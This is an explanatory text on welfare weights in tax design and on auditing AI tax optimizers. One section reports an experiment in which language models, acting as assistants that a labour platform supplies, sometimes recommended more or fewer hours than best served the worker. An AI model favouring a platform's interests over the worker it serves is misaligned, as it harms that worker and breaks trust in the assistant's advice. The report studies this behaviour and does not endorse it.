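The inverse-optimum method also assumes that taxpayers choose their own hours, so the $12,500 drop in a top earner's income didn't count as a further loss of welfare in the top-rate example. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when an AI agent makes the choice instead, as when an assistant recommends working hours or a platform's software assigns shifts. The agent may misjudge what the worker wants or serve someone else's interests.

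They define the execution wedge as the change in a worker's well-being from earning one more dollar, starting from the hours the agent chose:

ξ = U_c × (1 − T′) + U_ℓ/θ

Here U_c is the well-being from an extra dollar of spending, T′ is the marginal tax rate, U_ℓ is the effect on well-being of an extra hour of work (a negative number), and θ is hourly pay. If workers choose their own hours freely, the wedge is zero. The wedge is negative if the agent has them working too much and positive if it has them working too little.

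Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour, keeps 60% of it, and would give up $20 to avoid the last hour of work. Each dollar earned adds 60 cents to take-home pay and takes effort the worker values at 80 cents, so the wedge is −20 cents.

If the top earners in the example have this wedge, their $12,500 drop in income makes them $2,500 better off. A one-point tax increase then costs each of them $7,500 instead of $10,000. The government still gains $5,000, so a 40% rate is best if their weight is 5,000/7,500, or 0.67. If the wedge is +20 cents, the increase costs each of them $12,500 and the implied weight is 0.40. The auditor would have recovered 0.5 in both cases.

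The general tax formula becomes

G(z) = 1 − a(z) × e(z) × [T′ + χ(z)]/(1 − T′)

where G(z) is still the average weight of people who earn more than z. The new term, χ(z), is the average wedge at income z, after multiplying each worker's wedge in money terms by that worker's welfare weight. Workers whose incomes respond more to taxes count for more in this average. Suppose half the workers at z have an adjusted wedge of −0.2 and an elasticity of 0.8, and the other half have +0.2 and 0.2. The simple average is zero, but χ is −0.12, because a tax change mostly affects the people who are working too much.

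### Why tax data can't reveal the wedge

Zhang and colleagues call income "welfare-opaque" when the same tax data are compatible with different effects on welfare. They prove that this can happen even if people's preferences, their abilities and the tax schedule are all the same.

A simplified version of the argument has two workers, Ann, who earns $20 an hour, and Ben, who earns $40. In one economy, their agents have them each work 40 hours a week, so Ann earns $800 and Ben $1,600. In another, Ann's agent has her work 80 hours to earn $1,600, while Ben's has him work 20 hours to earn $800. The tax authority sees the same two incomes in both economies. If the agents also respond to taxes in the same way at each income, it sees the same responses too. But a tax that reduces the $1,600 income helps Ann much more in the second economy than it would help Ben in the first.

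In another proof, Zhang and colleagues keep the agents' behaviour fixed and change how much people dislike an extra hour of work. The data and the weights on a simple transfer of money stay the same, but the effect of a tax reform changes.

An auditor who knows only a range for the wedge can still bound the weight. If the wedge for top earners lies between −20 and +20 cents, their weight lies between 0.40 and 0.67. If better evidence puts the wedge between −5 cents and zero, the weight lies between 0.50 and 0.53. Zhang and colleagues use the same approach to bound the effect of a reform. With a weight of 0.5, the one-point increase appears to leave welfare unchanged, but with a wedge of up to 20 cents either way, it could raise or lower welfare by as much as $1,250 per top earner.

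Surveys of how many hours people want to work, and records of what agents recommended and when workers overruled them, could narrow the range. Giving a random group of workers access to an agent would show how it changes their behaviour.

### An experiment with five language models

To see how agents might behave, Zhang and colleagues asked five language models to choose a worker's weekly hours. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek's chat model, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen-Plus. Each prompt listed 27 options, from 5 to 70 hours, with the resulting income, unmet need, fatigue and well-being score for the worker. The researchers varied hourly pay from $11.54 to $57.70 and the tax rate from 10% to 35%, and ran each model at three levels of randomness.

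The model was tested under four sets of instructions. One told it to choose as the worker, and another told it to act as a loyal assistant. Both told it to pick the option with the highest score. In the other two, the assistant was supplied by a labour platform that profits from completed work, and the platform sent it mild or aggressive signals in favour of more work. The model had to decide for itself how to balance these signals against the worker's well-being. Including repeats, there were 4,500 runs.

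The loyal assistants chose the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs, and the models acting as workers did so in 449 of 450. The table shows the 720 runs per model in which the assistant had a conflict of interest.

| Model | Too many hours | Too few hours | Best option | Average difference (hours a week) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
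| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

The averages hide large differences between workers. Qwen recommended 5.2 hours too many for the lowest-paid worker and 5.4 too few for the worker at the 25th percentile of pay. These errors nearly cancel out in the average. Most of GLM's cuts were for the highest-paid worker. An auditor who assumed a single wedge for everyone would miss these patterns.

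A wedge measured at one tax rate may also not hold at another. For the lowest-paid worker, raising the rate from 10% to 35% lowered the best option from 35 hours to 32.5, but GPT-5.4 mini's average recommendation rose from about 39 hours to 42. The model may have put extra weight on covering the worker's basic needs, which took 45 hours.

The loyal assistants' perfect record is only partly reassuring, because the prompt gave them the score of every option. In a follow-up, the models ranked a few options for the worker's benefit, with no platform involved. They put the best option first in all 89 valid answers when they saw the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they calculated the scores from a formula. Claude got all 18 of its formula answers right. An agent's poor arithmetic can therefore create a wedge even when the agent has no conflict of interest.

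The recommendations were about invented workers, and real workers could ignore them. The experiment is good evidence that models resolve the same conflict differently, but it can't show how large the wedge is in any real labour market. It is also relevant to simulations such as LLM Economist, whose workers are language models. If those workers choose their hours badly, the inverse-optimum formula needs the same correction there.

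### What each check allows an auditor to claim

| Check | Claim that a good result supports |
| --- | --- |
| Train the planner again from several random starting points | The weights don't depend on the luck of one run |
| Move each rate by one step, let the workers adapt and recalculate the score | Changing any single rate by one step would not improve the score |
| Recover known weights from newly trained planners | The audit method works for weights like these in this economy, within the error measured |
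| Relax the limits on rates and add forbidden instruments | The weights don't come from the limits tested |
| Compare the simulated population and its costs with real data | The weights cover the groups and costs on the list |
| Read the reward code and check what each variable measures | The planner was trained on this objective and not on another that fits the same schedule |
| Measure the execution wedge, or put bounds on it | The weights hold, within a stated range, even where AI agents choose people's hours |

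## Comparing with the weights of existing governments

If an audit finds that a tax optimizer gives top earners a weight of 0.4, that number is hard to judge without knowing what weights governments use. Economists have used the inverse-optimum method to estimate the weights implied by several national tax systems, and an auditor can compare the optimizer's weights with these estimates. Some designers copy a government's weights into the optimizer's objective, which is a good idea only if those weights are justified.

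### Estimates from four countries

Bourguignon and Spadaro studied France, Hendren studied the United States, and Bastani and Lundberg studied Sweden. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the method to the tax plans that four parties submitted for official costing before the 2002 election.

| Country and period | Data | Main elasticity | Weights on workers, from low to high incomes |
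| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, 1995 | Household survey, single workers | 0.1 and 0.5 | Fall with income, and may turn negative for the top 5% |
| United States, 2012 | All income tax returns | 0.3 | Fall from about 1.15 to 0.65 |
| Sweden, 1971–2012 | Tax registers, childless singles aged 25 to 59 | 0.2 | Low at the bottom, highest near the middle, negative at the top |
| Netherlands, 2002 | Survey of 29,229 employees | 0.2 | Rise from the poor to the middle, then fall to about zero |

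In a large population, the AI Economist's objective of equality times productivity counts a dollar nine times as much at the 10th percentile as at the 90th. Hendren's weights for the United States never differ by more than a factor of two. An optimizer with the AI Economist's objective would probably redistribute far more than the US tax system does, if both faced the same economy.

Sweden's weights have gone far in the other direction from the American ones. Its effective top tax rate, including payroll and consumption taxes, reached 91% in 1982. Bastani and Lundberg's weights for the highest earners range from −6 to −0.2 over the whole period and have stayed just above −1 since the early 1990s. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the later weights are positive.

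### Comparing like with like

The auditor has to recalculate the program's weights with the same elasticity and definition of tax as the study used. In the French data, the effective marginal rate on single workers rises from 18% at the bottom to 36% at the top, and health insurance contributions add about 15 points throughout. The negative French weights at the top depend largely on counting these contributions as a tax. An auditor who compared the French results with a program schedule that leaves the contributions out could mistake a difference in accounting for a difference in values.

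The same tax rate and elasticity can imply different weights in two countries, because the inverse-optimum formula also depends on a, which describes how spread out top incomes are. It is about 1.5 in the United States and 3.16 in the Dutch data. With an elasticity of 0.2, a top rate of 60% implies a weight of 0.55 in the United States and 0.05 in the Netherlands. Dutch top incomes are closer together, so a higher top rate there raises less revenue for each dollar of income it discourages.

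Hendren warns against applying one country's weights to another. His weights depend on each country's existing taxes and incomes, and he sees no reason to expect them to hold elsewhere.

### Low weights on the working poor

In Sweden and the Netherlands, low-paid workers have lower weights than middle earners, whereas economists usually assume that weights fall steadily as income rises. In most years, the Swedish weights rise with income up to about the 40th or 50th percentile. The Dutch weights rise up to the most common income, about €30,000, for all four parties and at every elasticity that Jacobs and colleagues tried.

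The Dutch result arises partly because benefits shrink as people earn more. Marginal tax rates rise towards €30,000, where families lose housing and child subsidies. Where the rate is rising, a small tax cut at a given income is expensive. People earning just above that income work less to qualify, while people just below work more, but the first group was paying a higher marginal rate, so the government loses more revenue than it gains from these changes. The inverse-optimum method treats that expense as a sign that the government values the recipients highly. A benefit rule meant to concentrate help on the poor can therefore look like favouritism towards the middle class.

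Bastani and Lundberg leave open whether the Swedish pattern reflects support for the middle class or politicians' pursuit of the median voter. They also mention that the tax data leave out the childcare, health care and education that Sweden provides to everyone. Isaak and Jessen's simulation for Germany suggests another explanation, since they found only slightly lower weights for the working poor once people could jump between distant incomes.

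The weight of people without work in Sweden varied between 1.6 and 3.3, far above that of low-paid workers. But Bastani and Lundberg calculate it as a remainder, using the fact that all weights average one. If 70% of people work and their average weight is 0.6, the other 30% must have a weight of (1 − 0.7 × 0.6)/0.3, or 1.93. If the workers' average is really 0.7, the figure drops to 1.70, so an error in the workers' average causes an error more than twice as large in the non-workers' weight. The study also counts anyone who earns less than the welfare benefit as a non-worker, a group that in some years makes up over a third of the sample.

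### When a government uses several taxes

Most of these studies combine several taxes into one rate. Jacobs and colleagues, for example, add indirect and corporate taxes to the income tax. The combined rate captures more of what people pay, but it hides any differences between the welfare weights that each tax implies.

Bergstrom and Dodds's 2026 theory makes it possible to look for such disagreements in systems that tax both income and savings. Suppose the income tax implies a weight of 0.5 for a group of top earners and the savings tax implies 0.8 for the same people. Cutting their income tax by an amount worth one dollar to them then costs the government 50 cents. Raising their savings tax enough to make them one dollar worse off brings in 80 cents. The government could do both, leave these people as well off as before and keep 30 cents, so no single set of weights can explain both taxes.

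Taxes on goods can also be inconsistent with ordinary values. Bourguignon and Spadaro recount that Ahmad and Stern calculated the weights implied by India's indirect taxes in 1984 and found that some people's were negative. An auditor who wants a government benchmark should therefore calculate the weights from each major tax separately where the data allow it. If the weights differ between taxes, the government has no single set to use as a benchmark.

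### The case for copying a government's weights

A designer who writes weights into an optimizer makes a moral decision on behalf of millions of people. Taking the weights from existing tax policy seems to avoid this, because elected politicians set the tax rates, voters can remove those politicians, and the top rate of income tax is often a major election issue. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, think public debate may have produced judgments that moral philosophers and economists have overlooked.

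Hendren treats the weights as the cost of moving money between people through taxes, a justification that doesn't require the tax system to be fair. Suppose a new policy would give a rich group $100 and cost a poor group $70. Unweighted cost-benefit analysis approves it, with a gain of $30. With Hendren's weights, the total is 100 × 0.65 − 70 × 1.15, or −$15.50. The government could instead cut the rich group's taxes by $100, which would cost the government $65, and raise the poor group's taxes by $70, which would bring in $80.50. Both groups would be as well off as under the policy, and the government would have $15.50 left over, so the policy is wasteful whatever anyone thinks about inequality.

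This is a good argument for using the weights to choose a road project or a market rule, but a much weaker one for using them in a program that designs the tax schedule. An optimizer with weights recovered from the current schedule, the same elasticities and the same permitted taxes should recommend no change. Any change it does recommend must come from a difference in its model, a new policy instrument or a mistake in its search.

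### The case against

Existing tax rates also reflect things that nobody would want to copy, such as inertia. The Dutch left-wing parties gave the poor somewhat higher weights and the rich somewhat lower ones than the right-wing parties did, but the differences were small, and every party's weights were close to those of the existing tax system. Marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, although the country had six governments and five general elections. Dutch politicians may simply agree about redistribution, but this is hard to reconcile with their rhetoric. Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" because a party may also be trying to win votes or prepare for coalition talks.

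Bastani and Lundberg estimate that Sweden's revenue-maximizing top tax rate was between 55% and 65% throughout the period, and the actual rate was always higher. The actual rates would have maximized revenue only if the elasticity had been between 0.03 and 0.16, but the government committee behind the tax reform of 1990–1991 believed it was 0.25 to 0.3. Politicians may have misunderstood the effects of the high rates, or they may have cared enough about equality to give up revenue for it.

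Copying these weights into an optimizer would be reckless in either case. With a weight of −6 on top earners, the optimizer would take up to $6 from the general population to make one top earner $1 poorer. If the original rates were a mistake, that mistake would become part of the optimizer's objective.

Unequal influence is a third problem. Lockwood and Weinzierl cite research by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy responds much more to the opinions of high earners than to those of middle earners. If this applies to taxes, the recovered weights partly reflect who has political power.

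### American weights before and after 1986

Lockwood and Weinzierl tested whether these weights are stable and believable enough to use. They inferred the weights from US federal income taxes for every year from 1979 to 2010, using an elasticity of 0.3.

The top 1% had an average weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Economists usually assume that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, which gives a much lower weight. Under that assumption, a dollar for the average member of the top 1% in 2007 was worth 3.9% as much as a dollar for the median family. The recovered weights were also nearly the same for everyone up to the 80th percentile, whereas the usual assumption makes a dollar at $60,000 worth a third as much as one at $20,000.

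A 1986 reform cut the top rate from 50% to 28%, which sharply raised the implied weight on high earners. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a = 1.5 in both cases, the top-rate formula gives a weight of 0.55 at the old rate and 0.83 at the new one. It seems unlikely that Americans changed their minds about the rich this much within a few years. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that the reform may instead have brought taxes closer to what people already wanted. The reform also removed many deductions, so the old 50% rate may have overstated what high earners paid on an extra dollar.

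An optimizer that copied the 2010 weights could rank policies differently from one that copied the 1980 weights. Using the 2010 weights, Lockwood and Weinzierl calculate that Americans would have given up 4.3% of the income growth since 1979 to have everyone's income grow at the same rate. With the 1980 weights, the figure is about three times as high.

Lockwood and Weinzierl describe the puzzle as three statements that can't all be true:

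- The recovered weights reflect the public's values.
- The public believes that the elasticity is within the range most economists accept, up to about 0.4.
- The public gives high earners very little weight.

They found no sign that the second statement is false. For the recovered weights to approach zero at the top, people would have to believe that the elasticity is about 1 or more. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises lawmakers, put it at 0.1 to 0.3 in 1978 and used the same range in 2012.

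Lockwood and Weinzierl call the survey evidence on the first statement inconclusive. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a substantial majority said that upper-income people paid too little tax, which seems to count against the statement. Lockwood and Weinzierl put the same question to 200 people online, after showing some of them how much federal income tax each income group pays. Those who saw the figures were much less likely to answer "too little". The experiment was small, with about 50 people in each group, and showing people a chart of tax payments itself steers their answers. But it does show that the Gallup result depends on what people have in mind when they answer.

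The case for copying existing governments' weights is weak, because its main appeal is that the weights come from the public, and the most detailed American test couldn't establish that they do. An auditor can still use them as a benchmark. A finding such as "this program puts less weight on top earners than the 2010 tax code did" is informative even if the tax code was unfair.

### Copying each state's priorities in a pandemic

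The team behind the AI Economist has copied government priorities in practice. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strict their restrictions are, and a federal planner chooses how much money to send to households, up to $55 per person per day. Each government tries to maximize

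F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

where H is a health index based on deaths and E is an economic index based on output. With no restrictions, H is 0 and E is 1. With the strictest restrictions, H is 1 and E is 0. The number α is the priority a government gives to health.

Trott and colleagues wanted to judge the AI's policies by each government's own standards, so they estimated α from what that government did in 2020. They assumed the best achievable combinations of health and output lie on the curve E = (1 − H)^x, and chose x so that the curve passes through the actual outcome. They looked for the α under which that outcome was the best point on the curve.

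The printed formula instead picks the α that gives the actual outcome the highest score. Suppose a state ended up with H = 0.36 and E = 0.8. Its score is 0.8 − 0.44α, which is highest when α is zero. Because the score is linear in α, the formula would give every state a priority of 0 or 1, depending on which index was larger.

The accompanying text describes the right calculation, which is to find the best H for a given α and then solve for α. Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives

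α/(1 − α) = x × (1 − H)^(x−1)

In the example, x is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.625 and α is 0.38. The formula works only if x is below 1. Otherwise it gives the worst point on the curve, and the best policy is to open or close completely.

The results suggest that the error is only in the printed formula. In one experiment, Trott and colleagues multiplied the federal ratio α/(1 − α) by four, and the planner's behaviour changed greatly. If α had been 0 or 1, the ratio would have been zero or infinite, and multiplying it by four would not have changed it. An auditor should still confirm this in the code.

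The estimate also depends on the assumed curve, because many curves pass through the same three points. If each further gain in health reduces output by more than the last, the example is consistent with any α between 0.36 and 0.56. If the economic index is proportional to output, and closing the state completely would save 10,000 lives and cost $50 billion, an α of 0.36 implies a value of about $2.8 million per life and an α of 0.56 implies about $6.3 million.

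More seriously, the calibration assumes the governments had done as well as they could by their own standards. Trott and colleagues then report that the AI's policies achieved a better balance between deaths and unemployment, and that federal welfare was 4.7% higher. If the AI could improve on the actual outcomes, the estimates of α rest on a false assumption. Some of the gap may arise because the calibration ends in December 2020 while the comparison runs to April 2021.

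The other source of the 4.7% gain is that the AI spent much less. It paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. But the objective makes this almost inevitable. Each dollar paid out adds a dollar to the federal economic index but subtracts the larger cost of borrowing it, so payments always lower the index. The only reason to send money is then to persuade states to accept stricter rules. The objective gives no value to helping a family that has lost its income. The simulation couldn't have measured that value anyway, because it assumes that the pandemic and unemployment affect everyone in the same way.

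When Trott and colleagues multiplied the health ratio by four, payments rose to $4.4 trillion, or roughly $13,000 per resident. The actual payments of $630 billion lie between this result and the original one. Congress probably paid more than the original result because it wanted to support people's incomes, which the objective leaves out, though the difference could also mean that the government cared more about health than the calibration suggests. As in the problem of several taxes, restrictions and payments imply different priorities for the same government.

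Copying a government's weights also copies any neglect. If a governor did little to prevent deaths in 2020, the calibration gives that state a low α, and the AI then plans for its residents as though their lives mattered less. Trott and colleagues don't endorse their policies for actual use, and they write that future users should specify their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards. The calibration is a reasonable way to test whether a program can beat a government at its own goals, but it needs better evidence of what those goals were.

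### Negishi weights copy the world's distribution of income

The Negishi weights in climate-economy models are a much older example of copying. Modelers choose them so that the existing gap between rich and poor regions is optimal in the model.

Suppose the North and the South have equal populations, with incomes of $40,000 and $10,000 per person, and well-being is the logarithm of income. A dollar does four times as much good in the South. A planner who weights everyone's well-being equally would therefore transfer money until both regions had $25,000. Negishi weights prevent this by multiplying well-being by 1.6 in the North and 0.4 in the South. The planner now maximizes

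1.6 × ln(North's income) + 0.4 × ln(South's income)

and the best way to divide the total of $50,000 is $40,000 and $10,000, exactly as before. If the total doubled, the best division would be $80,000 and $20,000.

The weights then affect decisions that don't involve transfers. Imagine a cut in emissions that costs each person in the North $15 and saves each person in the South $10 in climate damage. With Negishi weights, every dollar counts the same, so the policy loses $5. With equal weights on well-being, the South's $10 is worth as much as $40 in the North, so the policy easily passes. If the South paid the $10 and the North gained the $15, the policy would pass with Negishi weights and fail with equal weights.

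A modeller can simply rule out transfers, as Lang did, to keep a model from recommending that rich countries give away a large part of their income. Defenders of the weights can fairly say that such a recommendation is useless because rich countries won't follow it, but this doesn't justify the weights. A modeller who doubts that rich countries would sign a costly treaty can add that as a limit too. Anyone who reads the model's assumptions can see both limits.

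Hendren's argument for his own weights doesn't justify these either. It depends on a government being able to compensate people through its tax system. No government can tax the whole world, so the poor region has no comparable way to receive compensation. The only remaining justification for these weights is their use in forecasting markets.

Anyone who trains a reinforcement-learning planner on a model of this kind would also have to choose whether to fix the weights or recalculate them. If the program calculates them once and keeps them fixed, it behaves as described above. If it recalculates them from current incomes at every step and makes them sum to a constant, a region that grows richer also gains a larger weight. In the example, an extra dollar would then have a weight of 2.19 in the North and −0.19 in the South, so the planner would earn a reward for making the South, the poor region,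 slightly poorer. This is the reverse of the AI Economist's inverse-income problem. The same one-dollar test of the reward function would reveal this problem.

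## Choosing weights that can be defended

A designer who doesn't want to copy the weights behind an existing tax system still has to give the optimizer some weights. The easiest to cite are those that governments publish for their own analysts. The designer can also start from a principle of fairness, ask the public, or decline to settle on a single set.

### Official weights

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) is the manual that British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. Its current edition, from February 2026, contains this formula:

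weight of a group = (median income in the country ÷ median income in the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They then calculate each person's weight by dividing the median income by that person's income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. The exponent is an estimate of λ, which sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. An extra pound for someone on half the median income therefore counts 2^1.3, or 2.46, times as much as an extra pound for someone on the median.

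In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, offered agencies the same formula with an exponent of 1.4. This raises the figure to 2.64. The formula was part of a revised Circular A-4, the main guidance on analysing regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the Office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Agencies had little time to use it. The first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register came from the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, according to *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), whose author worked on it. A designer can therefore cite 1.3 as current British policy, but can cite 1.4 only as an estimate that the US government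 once adopted.

The British government uses 1.3 in some analyses but a lower exponent to discount future benefits. Discounting also depends on the exponent because future generations will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Exponent | Quarter of median income | Half | Median | Double |
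| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 6.06 | 2.46 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | 6.96 | 2.64 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | 0.35 |

These weights have a published rationale and depend on evidence about the value of money rather than on the designer's politics. But they leave out the moral factor, which the designer would have to add separately.

Official weights are meant for judging a given proposal, and they can give bad results when a program uses them to search through thousands of policies. If the program calculates the weights once from today's incomes and keeps them fixed, it will keep sending money to a poor household after the household has become rich. It's safer to use an objective whose derivative equals the official weight at every income. For an exponent of 1.3, this is the sum of −y^(−0.3)/0.3 over everyone, where y is a person's income divided by today's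 median.

These weights also need rescaling because they equal one for the median person but don't average one. In a population split equally between people on half the median income, the median and twice the median, the average weight is 1.29. A program that weighted benefits but counted each pound of tax at face value would score taking £1 from everyone and giving it straight back as a gain. Very low incomes can also distort the score. Someone on 1% of the median income has a weight of about 400, so one simulated worker with a bad year could dominate the total.

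### The argument for leaving dollars unweighted

Suppose a flood barrier costs taxpayers on the median income $250 and saves a household on half the median $100 in damage. With an exponent of 1.4, the benefit counts as $264 and the barrier passes. But the government could instead raise $150 from the same taxpayers, lose $50 to administration and reduced work, and give the household $100. The household would be as well off as with the barrier, and the taxpayers $100 better off. Many economists conclude that analysts should judge projects in unweighted dollars and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits.

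*Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* makes a related criticism of the 2023 weights, that applying them to property losses could be substantially inefficient. It also warns that the weights could protect people unequally against deadly risks. People with higher incomes will pay more for safety, but this offsets the lower weight on their dollars only if their willingness to pay rises with income at the same rate as the weight falls. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to income, an exponent of 1.4 would make the life of someone with twice the median income count 24% less than the life of someone with the median income.

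But somebody has to make the transfer, and if the legislature won't, rejecting the barrier just leaves the household with the damage. When the transfer is available, Hendren's weights, which measure what it costs to move money through the tax system, seem better than either equal weights or an exponent of 1.4. None of this helps when the optimizer itself sets the taxes.

Choi's *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* defends unweighted totals more modestly, as a possible stand-in for better standards that are hard to compute, such as social welfare. This defense is weak for an optimizer that already tracks every simulated person's income, because weighting the total takes one more line of code. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses modelling and data problems with the 2023 guidance. For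 example, an agency may not know who ends up paying for a rule. A simulation always produces an answer, but that answer can be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

### Weights that depend on desert, luck or need

Official weights are the same for two households with the same adjusted income. Many people think how a household became poor also matters. Saez and Stantcheva designed their generalized weights to reflect such views and work through several examples.

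One of these separates people who can't work from those they call free loaders, who would take a job if there were no benefits. Suppose that 80% of adults work and all earn the same, that a dollar counts twice as much for a non-worker as for a worker, and that the elasticity of total earnings is 0.25. Saez and Stantcheva's formula for the best flat tax is

τ = (1 − ḡ)/(1 − ḡ + e)

where ḡ is the weight of workers relative to the average. Here ḡ is 1/(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), or 0.83, and the best tax rate is 40%. Now suppose that a quarter of the non-workers are free loaders and get a weight of zero. The average weight of non-workers falls from 2 to 1.5, and the best rate falls to 27% if nothing else changes. Someone has to tell the optimizer how large this group is, and no data show directly what people would do in a world without benefits.

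If a utilitarian optimizer has data on people's height or sex, it will set a higher tax rate for the group that responds less to taxes, which many people consider unfair. Saez and Stantcheva's weights allow different rates only if the group with the higher rate also benefits. Suppose one group has an elasticity of 1.5, so that a rate of 40% raises the most revenue from it. If a common rate of 30% would raise enough money, both groups pay 30%. If the common rate would have to be 45%, the responsive group pays 40% instead. This raises more revenue from that group, so the other group also pays less than 45%. This result requires weights that depend on the reform being considered as well as on the people it affects.

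In the *Online Appendix for "Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory"*, Saez and Stantcheva also consider a society that wants to share income from luck but let people keep what they earn through effort. A person has a weight of one if their income after tax is no more than their earned income plus the average luck income, and zero otherwise. If effort responds strongly to taxes when they are low, but little effort is left when they are high, there can be one optimal tax rate below 50% and another above 90%. An optimizer could stop at either, depending on whether it started with low or high taxes. Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that the weights provide no way to say which is better.

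### How such weights can lead in a circle

The circular rankings that Sher proved possible are a deeper problem. His simplest example uses weights that rise with the tax a person pays, as a libertarian might want. In a version with round numbers, three people with the same abilities live in different regions, one each in the East, the Interior and the West. Anyone facing a fixed tax bill will earn $40,000, through effort they would pay $20,000 to avoid. A fixed bill of $20,000 therefore leaves them exactly as well off as a 100% tax rate, under which they would earn nothing and pay nothing.

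The table shows four policies. Each raises $30,000.

| Policy | East pays | Interior pays | West pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $20,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| A* | $20,100 | $0 | $9,900 |
| B* | $100 | $20,000 | $9,900 |
| B | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The weights rank them as follows:

1. A is better than A*. The only difference is that A* moves $100 from East to West. East already pays more tax, so East's dollars count for more.
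2. A* and B* are equally good. East and Interior trade tax systems, which leaves everyone exactly as well off as before.
3. B* is better than B. It moves $100 from East to West, and this time East pays less tax, so West's dollars count for more.
4. B and A are equally good, because East and Interior trade tax systems again.

So A is better than A*, which is as good as B*, which is better than B, which is as good as A.

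An optimizer that follows these weights one small step at a time could go from B to B*, A*, A and back to B. Suppose the weight is 1.5 for someone who pays $20,000, 1 for someone who pays $10,000 and 0.5 for someone who pays nothing. Each of the two improvements is then worth about $50. After ten cycles, the optimizer would have logged about $1,000 of gains, even though everyone would be paying the same tax as at the start.

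Not every program with such weights will circle. The policies in the example are wasteful because one person always faces a 100% tax rate, so a program that looks for the largest improvement might leave the circle and settle on a schedule that no small change improves. But the gains in its log still wouldn't measure how much better the last policy is than the first. An auditor can check for this problem by taking the program through a series of small reforms that ends where it began and adding up the gains. If the objective is consistent, the total is zero, apart from rounding.

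Sher's theorem covers taxes that depend only on income. The circles can be arbitrarily small, so staying close to the current schedule doesn't avoid them. The proof assumes that people's effort doesn't depend on how rich they are, though Sher expects a similar result without this assumption.

The theorem allows some ideas of fairness. A person's weight may depend on their well-being and on characteristics that taxes can't change, but it must not change when their income and taxes change and their well-being stays the same. So giving extra weight to people born with a disability causes no circles, but giving it to people who pay more tax does, unless incomes are fixed, because then a higher tax always means lower well-being.

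### What defenders answer, and two alternatives

Saez and Stantcheva present their theory as local, meaning that it judges small changes around a given tax system. They expect most applications to have only one optimum, and they prove that no small reform from an optimum could make everyone better off if the weights aren't negative. They also show that once the optimum is known, one can find fixed weights on people's well-being that would justify it. This is a reasonable defence for an economist judging whether one particular reform is fair. It works less well for an optimizer, which has to compare many policies during its search and can't use the fixed weights because they are unknown until the search ends.

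Sher proposes putting the moral concern into the objective itself. For someone who cares about well-being but also thinks that taxation violates people's rights, the objective could be

W = α × (total well-being) − (1 − α) × (total moral cost of the taxes people pay)

This objective ranks all policies consistently, but it can give a higher rank to a policy that leaves everyone slightly worse off, if that policy violates fewer rights. Sher accepts this as part of taking rights seriously. Sher also shows that no set of welfare weights is equivalent to this objective, so an auditor who applied the inverse-optimum method to a tax schedule based on it would get misleading weights.

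*Fairness Gaps for Earnings Tax Design* (Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys, 2025) also starts from a complete measure of welfare. It compares each person's actual well-being, measured in money, with the well-being that person should have in a fair society. One parameter sets how much society dislikes these gaps, and another sets how far society should compensate people for lower productivity. According to an earlier version, *Fair Earnings Tax Reforms* (2023), this second parameter can represent views from libertarianism to an equal division of resources. For a designer who wants desert in the objective, this approach seems a better starting point than free-standing weights, because people can debate the two parameters and the program can't rank policies in a cycle.

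### Asking the public

Saez and Stantcheva's appendix also reports an online survey that 1,111 people completed. Most questions described two people or families and asked which was more deserving of a $1,000 tax break.

| Comparison | First more deserving | Equally deserving | Second more deserving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earns $50,000, pays $15,000 in tax / earns $40,000, pays $5,000 | 54.8% | 37.3% | 7.9% |
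| Earns $50,000, pays $10,000 / earns $40,000, pays $10,000 | 3.6% | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| Loves spending money / is frugal, same income | 4.1% | 74.4% | 21.5% |
| Works 60 hours at $10 / works 20 hours at $30 | 42.7% | 54.4% | 2.9% |

The two families in the first row have the same income after tax, so most respondents cared about the tax itself. The second row shows that they also cared about disposable income. The third row is awkward for utilitarians, who should favour the person who gets more out of spending money. Respondents also ranked four people on benefits. 57.5% put a disabled person first, and 37.3% chose an unemployed person looking for work. Only about 5% chose either of the other two, who weren't looking for work.

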